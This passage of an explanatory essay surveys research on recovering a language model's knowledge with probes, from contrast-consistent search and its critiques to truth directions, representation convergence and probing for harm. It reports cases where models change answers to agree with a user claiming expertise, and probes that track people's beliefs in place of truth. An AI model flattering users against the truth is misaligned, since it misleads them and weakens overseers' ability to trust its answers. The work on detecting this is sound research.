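Suppose the probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both would have a loss of 0.25. The probe's answer is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85, meaning that cats are mammals. If the two probabilities were swapped, the loss would still be 0.05, but the answer would be 0.15. A probe for truth and a probe for falsehood can therefore have the same loss. For their tests, the researchers chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also proposed a way to choose between the readings without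 labels.

Across five models and ten datasets, the label-free probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In the UnifiedQA model, a prompt full of wrong answers reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The label-free probe's accuracy did not fall. It was 82.1% without the prompt and 83.8% with it. This suggested that the probe was detecting something closer to knowledge than to the model's upcoming answer.

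### Why consistency is not enough

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has fewer than five words. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the others, and suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0. The total loss is therefore 0, and the probe's answer to every question is h, which shows only whether the question has the property.

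The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe. A linear probe can't compute every property, and the property that training finds depends on the activations and where training starts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Alongside contrast-consistent search, they tested two standard methods that ignore consistency and look for the main differences or clusters in the activations.

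In one experiment, the models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The label-free methods did well until the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The two standard methods mostly detected the added word instead. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results. Its probes differed only in their random starting weights, and many of them identified the added word every time.

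In a more realistic version, each text said that Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, thought the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was random, and all three methods found it instead of the tone of the review. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected only whether the text's ending, "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", matched the word used for Alice's opinion.

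That explanation does not fit a third experiment, in which Alice gave no opinion on the item being tested. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave the wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. They behaved like the human simulator, giving the answers Alice would have given. The standard methods were mostly accurate even on companies.

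One defense of the method, which Collin Burns suggested in 2022, is that a network has only a few truth-like features, so investigators could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think the list would be long, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. All of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. Stricter consistency tests would remove features that track random words such as "Banana", but not features that track a careful person's beliefs.

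### Newer methods and harder tests

Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a richer form of consistency. In one version of their method, a model labels a dataset, which the researchers split into parts. They relabel each part with a model trained on the others, remove contradictions, and repeat, which produces labels that predict one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this kind have matched training on correct labels. It attributes this to the methods favouring labels that are likely as a set under a pretrained model. This works if the correct labels are the most natural pattern to the model, but labels based on a political party's beliefs would also form a pattern.

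In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when truth is not the most prominent pattern. They compared label-free methods with probes trained on easy labelled examples and applied to harder ones. In one test, the methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

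Another test used statements collected by a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only one group of methods, which combined several probes, avoided this.

The researchers also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe, as real data often are. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random malicious command above a random safe one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only one method scored above 0.75. It was a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

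Canavan and colleagues also tried combining methods, but this helped only partly. They could measure these failures because they had kept the correct labels for testing. Someone who uses a label-free method because no labels exist couldn't check this way and might not notice a failure until it did serious damage.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on evaluations of varying quality and tells it the quality of each one. When the model is used, it is asked for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. No training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate, and the data don't determine whether it will extrapolate to the truth or to the judgment of a more attentive human.

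### One direction for truth, or many?

If a probe trained on simple facts detected truth in general, researchers could train it where labels are reliable and use it where they aren't. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that such probes generally fail on new tasks, and that the directions probes learn for different tasks are nearly at right angles to each other.

Some of these failures arise because a probe's results depend on which layer it reads, so testing a single layer can mislead. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on these statements from the fourth layer on. But between layers 4 and 10 they got negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards.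 A probe would do this if it detected whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the word "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation correctly. For arithmetic, and for counting cities in a list, probes could read truth only from later layers.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes for five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on each other's statements. They also found that the ordinary angle between two probes can mislead, because activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but if the variance of the activations is 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the two probes'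 readings have a correlation of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. Directions at right angles are therefore weak evidence of separate concepts. A measure that accounts for these differences in variance explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

However, the probes failed when people's opinions differed from the truth. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these cases. They did better on models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, but still scored below 0.75.

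In another set of examples, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as a lie. A probe that tracked only truth would score 0 on this set, and one that tracked only the user's expectations would score 1. The actual score was again about 0.55, which fits neither description.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, so the activations contain a direction that works for all of them. But finding this general direction required labelled examples of the model giving in to a user, which were available because the questions had known answers. Steering along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along the specific directions improved them, so the general direction may carry information that the model does not use.

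### Do different systems form the same concepts?

All these methods assume that the network has something that corresponds to the human concept. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost everything about it that matters at a distance depends on a few quantities, such as its temperature and pressure. Any system with limited computing power that needs to predict the gas would benefit from learning those quantities, whatever the system is made of. The same argument would explain why anyone who studies the Game of Life for long enough learns about gliders.

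In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a related claim that is easier to measure. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, the representations in different models become more alike as the models grow and improve, even between image models and text models, because all of them approach the statistical structure of the same world. To test this, researchers can give a vision model pictures and a language model their captions, find each item's nearest neighbours in both models, and count how many match.

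Matching neighbours are a fairly weak form of agreement. Suppose one model places a dog, a wolf and a lorry at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the lorry is much further away in the second. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected the earlier measurements for similarity that would arise by chance. Some of it arises because researchers often report the best match between any two layers, and larger models have more layers to try. Two models with 50 layers each offer 2,500 pairs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still had more matching neighbours after the correction, but their tendency to be more similar overall largely disappeared.

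Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend. They conclude that it is still unclear whether models converge in more than their neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores alone don't establish what a representation is about, and recommends studying how systems use their representations in tasks.

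People wrote the captions and chose what to photograph, so two models may agree because both learned from people, rather than because the world allows only one good set of concepts. This simpler explanation predicts human-like concepts in today's models, but not necessarily in a system that learns mostly from its own experiments.

Christiano and colleagues consider what they call ontology mismatch, where a system's concepts do not match ours. A predictor might work with atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast social trends without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messier cases, in which the computation doesn't divide into anything a person would recognise as a concept. A future network might predict how proteins fold with much less computation than any system would need to explain the folding to us. Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by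 assuming that the system and its developers use the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be if a question concerned something that has no counterpart in the system.

The networks studied so far show milder mismatches with human concepts. For the Othello model, investigators only had to replace "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs". Truth is harder because people have one word for it, while language models seem to have several overlapping directions, some of them specific to one kind of statement. An investigator can still match these directions to the human concept, but only with labelled examples of each kind of statement.

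### From diamonds to harm

The case for convergence is strongest for facts such as the location of a diamond, because much of what happens next depends on them. It also applies to some components of harm, such as death, injury and poverty. These have wide-ranging effects, so a good predictor of human affairs should represent them. But whether an event counts as harm also depends on whose interests matter and on what would otherwise have happened. A system could predict every physical consequence of an operation without representing it as a harm or a benefit.

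Human interests are also part of the world, however, and they affect what people complain about, prohibit and pay to avoid. Learning what people regard as harmful therefore helps a model predict human behaviour or writing. If models converged on a concept of harm, it would most likely be a representation of people's judgements, which is what the human simulator uses.

Some evidence is consistent with this. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on facts and logic also worked on ethical statements such as "I told the jury the correct information". But the labels for these statements recorded whether people generally recognise the behaviour as ethical, so we can't tell whether the probes detected something about ethics or only what most people would endorse.

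People's judgements about harm go wrong in two ways. If nobody knows that the powder in a meal is poisonous, people will wrongly call the meal harmless. This is the diamond problem again, and investigators can make test cases by hiding a fact from the judges and then revealing it. But people who know all the facts may still disagree, as in the case of the two thieves and Bob's two dollars. In that case, the network holds no hidden fact that would settle the disagreement. "The theft harmed Bob" and "the theft did not harm Bob" each belong to a consistent set of answers, one based on direct harm and the other on total harm, so investigators can't choose between them by searching for consistency.

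The search may give a confident answer even when people don't agree on one. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions, all the methods they tested gave about equally confident answers for both. A high score from a harm probe is therefore not evidence that the question has an agreed answer.

Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to concrete questions with clear answers, and argue that these may be enough to use an AI system safely. Investigators could study harm the same way, by asking who an action would affect and how well off each person would be with and without it. These questions have answers, although they are hard to find without trustworthy labels. People could then decide openly which differences to count as harm.
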